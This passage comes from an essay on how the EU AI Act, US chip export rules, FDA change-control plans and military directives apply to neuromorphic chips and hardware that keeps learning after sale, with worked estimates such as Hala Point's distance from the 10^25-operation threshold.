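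The paper's main evidence, a language model running on IBM's NorthPole, isn't relevant to the threshold. The threshold counts training compute, and IBM trained the model on other computers, so running it on a more efficient chip doesn't change the count. NorthPole also doesn't use spikes, so a model with 3 billion weights needs about 6 billion multiplications and additions per token on it, much as it would on an Nvidia H100. The paper's figure of a 73-fold energy advantage comes from comparing NorthPole handling 28 requests at once with an H100 handling one.

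A model below the compute threshold can still fall into the systemic-risk class under Article 51 if benchmarks and other tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company whose model is over the threshold may contest the presumption by showing what the model can and can't do. The same guidelines treat a smaller or more efficient variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, which should cover one compressed to fit a neuromorphic chip.

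The threshold has more pressing problems than neuromorphic hardware. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the threshold as under review. Article 51 already requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency".

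Kashif and colleagues propose that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy they use per output on a standard benchmark. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Loihi 2 to classify a handwritten digit, against 10 to 30 millijoules for a graphics processor. This measure is useful to buyers but a poor guide to danger. Using far less energy to read digits doesn't make a chip more dangerous, and a dangerous model on very efficient hardware would look harmless by this measure.

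### Eighty-three years on Hala Point

A rough calculation shows how far today's machines are from the threshold. Intel's figure for Hala Point, its largest neuromorphic system, is about 380 trillion synaptic operations per second. At Rager and Webster's rate of ten floating-point operations per synaptic operation, that is equivalent to 3.8 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. Running without a break, Hala Point would reach the threshold after

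10²⁵ / (3.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 83 years.

Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations. Hala Point would need ten months to reach 10²³, the level the European Commission uses as an indication that a language-generating model is general-purpose.

The conversion rate is uncertain because it rests on a single test, and other tasks give different rates. The monkey-movement task in NeuroBench would give a rate of about 28, which shortens the 83 years to 30. A more accurate version of the spiking network needed a hundred times as many operations, which would lengthen the estimate to about 3,000 years. These rates also come from running trained networks, while the threshold applies to training, for which there is no agreed rate. Intel's figure is a maximum that a real training run would probably not sustain.

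Even if the estimate is off by a factor of ten, nobody is going to secretly train a model past the compute threshold on Hala Point. The compute count fits neuromorphic hardware poorly, but for now no dangerous neuromorphic model is going unnoticed because of it.

A better argument against the threshold is that some systems could learn much more from the same amount of computation. Rager and Webster put the brain's energy use at 10⁻¹³ joules per equivalent operation. At 20 watts, that is 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 10²³ by the age of eighteen. If that is roughly right, a person reaches adulthood using about a hundredth of the computation that triggers the EU presumption. A machine that learned as efficiently could reach human ability without coming near the threshold. A brain-like algorithm on ordinary processors would raise the same problem.

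The Commission could still classify such a model by its capabilities, but it would have to know about the model first. A company can estimate a model's operation count before training starts, which gives regulators an early warning, whereas benchmarks are run later and only if someone decides to run them.

### Learning after sale

Most neuromorphic chips are far too limited to count as general-purpose models, so the Act's rules for high-risk systems matter more. High-risk systems include safety components in water and electricity supply, and AI in certain regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

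A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 makes an exception for systems that keep learning, because a strict reading of this rule could require endless reassessment of a chip that rewrites its weights every second. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

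Suppose the pump monitor from the previous section is meant to prevent accidents in a city's water supply. The provider could specify that no weight may move more than five steps from its approved value, and that the chip must recognise at least 44 of the 50 worn-bearing recordings every week or return to its last good snapshot. Learning within those limits would need no new assessment. Without such limits, if the chip lost its ability to recognise worn bearings, that would probably be a substantial modification, because nobody planned the change and it affects accuracy. Training the chip to detect the sound of intruders would change its purpose.

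Kashif and colleagues conclude that on-chip learning makes audit and certification "obsolete". For a chip with digital weights, this example suggests otherwise, since the provider can set exact limits and log every change. With memristors, the limits would need a margin for write errors and drift. The provider of a nanowire network could promise only a level of performance, with little evidence that the network would maintain it. The Act puts the burden of proof on the provider, so a system whose changes nobody can describe in advance fails to qualify for the exception and may be impossible to sell for a high-risk use. Kashif and colleagues also propose classifying chips by whether their weights are fixed, are still being learned or change through analog states. This would help, because those differences determine what evidence a provider can offer.

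The exception has weaknesses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A vague enough plan might cover almost any change. The water-supply monitor's provider would also carry out the assessment itself, since Article 43 requires no outside body for systems of that type. The Commission is preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

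Approving each system separately can also miss problems that arise when systems interact. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's provider updates it under an approved plan, making its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings outside the range its makers tested, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A building full of learning chips that respond to one another could have this problem continuously, even if every chip stayed within its own limits.

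Article 15 of the AI Act deals with a related danger, feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. Suppose technicians inspect a pump only when the monitor raises an alarm, and the chip learns from what they find. A worn bearing that it misses never becomes a training example, so the chip gets better at detecting the faults it already catches and keeps missing the rest. Random inspections would remove much of this risk. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions, so providers may have trouble working out what the Act requires of them.

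None of these high-risk rules applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them:

| Part of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as water supply | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

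The technical standards are late as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The new regulation may also leave a gap for learning chips. High-risk systems already on sale before the relevant date come under the rules only if their designs later change significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear that learning would ever count as a design change. If it doesn't, a monitor that a private company installs in November 2027 could keep changing through learning for years without an assessment.

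The rules depend on how the chip is used, so a factory that used the same chip would face different ones. If the chip only improved efficiency, and its failure would endanger nobody, it would not be a safety component. If it protected workers from a dangerous machine, most of the AI Act still wouldn't apply directly, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products governed by their own safety laws.

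### Data that nobody declared

The complaint about declared datasets is stronger. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria. This suits a company that gathers its data, trains a model and then sells it. But Article 3 defines training data more broadly, as any data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Every sound that changes the pump monitor's weights would seem to qualify, while also being "input data", on which the chip bases its output. Before selling the monitor, the provider can't check the quality of the sounds it will learn from later.

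Kashif and colleagues overstate the difficulty of auditing such data when they call it "virtually impossible". A microphone that takes 16,000 two-byte samples per second produces about 2.8 gigabytes a day, or one terabyte a year, which fits on a cheap disk, so the factory could keep everything the monitor learned from. The main obstacle is privacy, since a hearing aid that stored all its training data would record every conversation around its wearer, including those of people who never agreed to be recorded.

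EU data protection law applies alongside the AI Act, even when a chip learns from a live stream. Discarding the recordings protects bystanders but destroys the evidence an auditor would need to trace a bias. The provider could instead test the chip regularly on a fixed, documented dataset, which would reveal many biases but not where they came from. The Act's rules on feedback loops and on monitoring after sale push providers toward such testing, but neither rule makes an ambient stream count as a declared dataset.

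### How export rules count analog chips

The US rules of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China, had a clause for analog chips, although Kashif and colleagues warn that export controls based on computing power may miss neuromorphic chips entirely. For digital chips, officials multiplied the speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip with fast enough external connections needed a licence if the result was 4,800 or more. An analog operation has no bit length, so the rules treated it as having eight bits.

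BrainScaleS-2's synapses could in theory perform 32.8 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 32.8 × 8 ≈ 262. Its readout allows only 52 billion per second, which gives a score of 0.4. The score therefore depends heavily on whether officials count all the operations the analog circuits could perform or only those whose results can be read out.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test and adopted a new formula:

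total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The revised rules list neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips they cover. But they apply to chips with "digital processing units" and no longer have a separate clause for analog operations. A hybrid chip has digital units, but it is less clear how to count its analog multiplications, and a purely analog chip might not be covered at all. The department has changed its licensing terms several times since the revision.

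Today's spiking chips would fall below the 4,800 limit even if the rule were better worded. Hala Point performs 380 trillion synaptic operations per second on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, or about 0.33 trillion per chip. If each operation counts as a full multiply-and-add step on eight-bit numbers, one chip scores 2 × 0.33 × 8 ≈ 5.3, roughly 900 times below the limit, because it is slow by the standards of AI processors. The missing analog clause would start to matter if someone built an analog chip about 18 times faster than the theoretical peak of BrainScaleS-2's synapses, with a readout fast enough to match.

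### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a way to approve limited learning in medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA's 2024 guidance allows for changes that a device makes automatically and for changes that differ from one device to the next.

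A plan for a heart monitor with a learning chip might let the chip adapt to one patient's normal rhythm, but require it to detect the dangerous rhythm in all 300 stored recordings before it keeps an update. By the rule of three, a chip that passes probably misses no more than 1% of similar rhythms. Reusing the same recordings would slowly weaken that evidence, because some updates would pass only by happening to suit the test, so the manufacturer would need to add new recordings.

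Such a plan requires more testing with analog circuits, since each monitor has its own mismatch and learning history. A factory test would be weak evidence of how a particular patient's device behaves a year later, so every device would have to test itself. A device that fails its test must also enter a safe state. Nanowire networks can't be used if the plan relies on reloading the last approved state.

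### Weapons that learn

In *Beyond Mechanistic Control*, James Giordano (2025) of the US National Defense University argues that military AI built on brain-like principles would weigh many criteria at once and keep adjusting their weights through experience. Such a system might make sound tactical decisions in a way that nobody could reconstruct. Its past experience would become an "institutional memory" that commanders could find hard to audit, modify or reset. It might also read a meaning into an intercepted message that a human analyst would not.

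Giordano recommends starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, where people make the final decisions, and giving the system more autonomy only as experience and methods of oversight improve. The essay describes possible systems and reports no experiment with a neuromorphic chip. Giordano's worry about resetting is too general, since operators can reset a chip with digital weights. But any machine that learns in use may, as Giordano warns, pass verification today and behave differently after further experience.

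The rules on weapons depend on how they are used, whatever hardware they contain. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a commander still has that duty when a weapon uses an unusual processor. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and new testing after changes to a system. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

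This reply is right about which rules apply, but a military still needs evidence that a weapon complies with them. If every change requires new tests, a weapon that learns during a mission would differ from the tested version almost at once. The simplest way to comply would be to train the chip, switch off learning, and then test and deploy it in that fixed state. A military that wanted its weapons to adapt in combat would have to show in advance that no permitted change could affect how they select targets, and nobody can yet prove that for a large spiking network.
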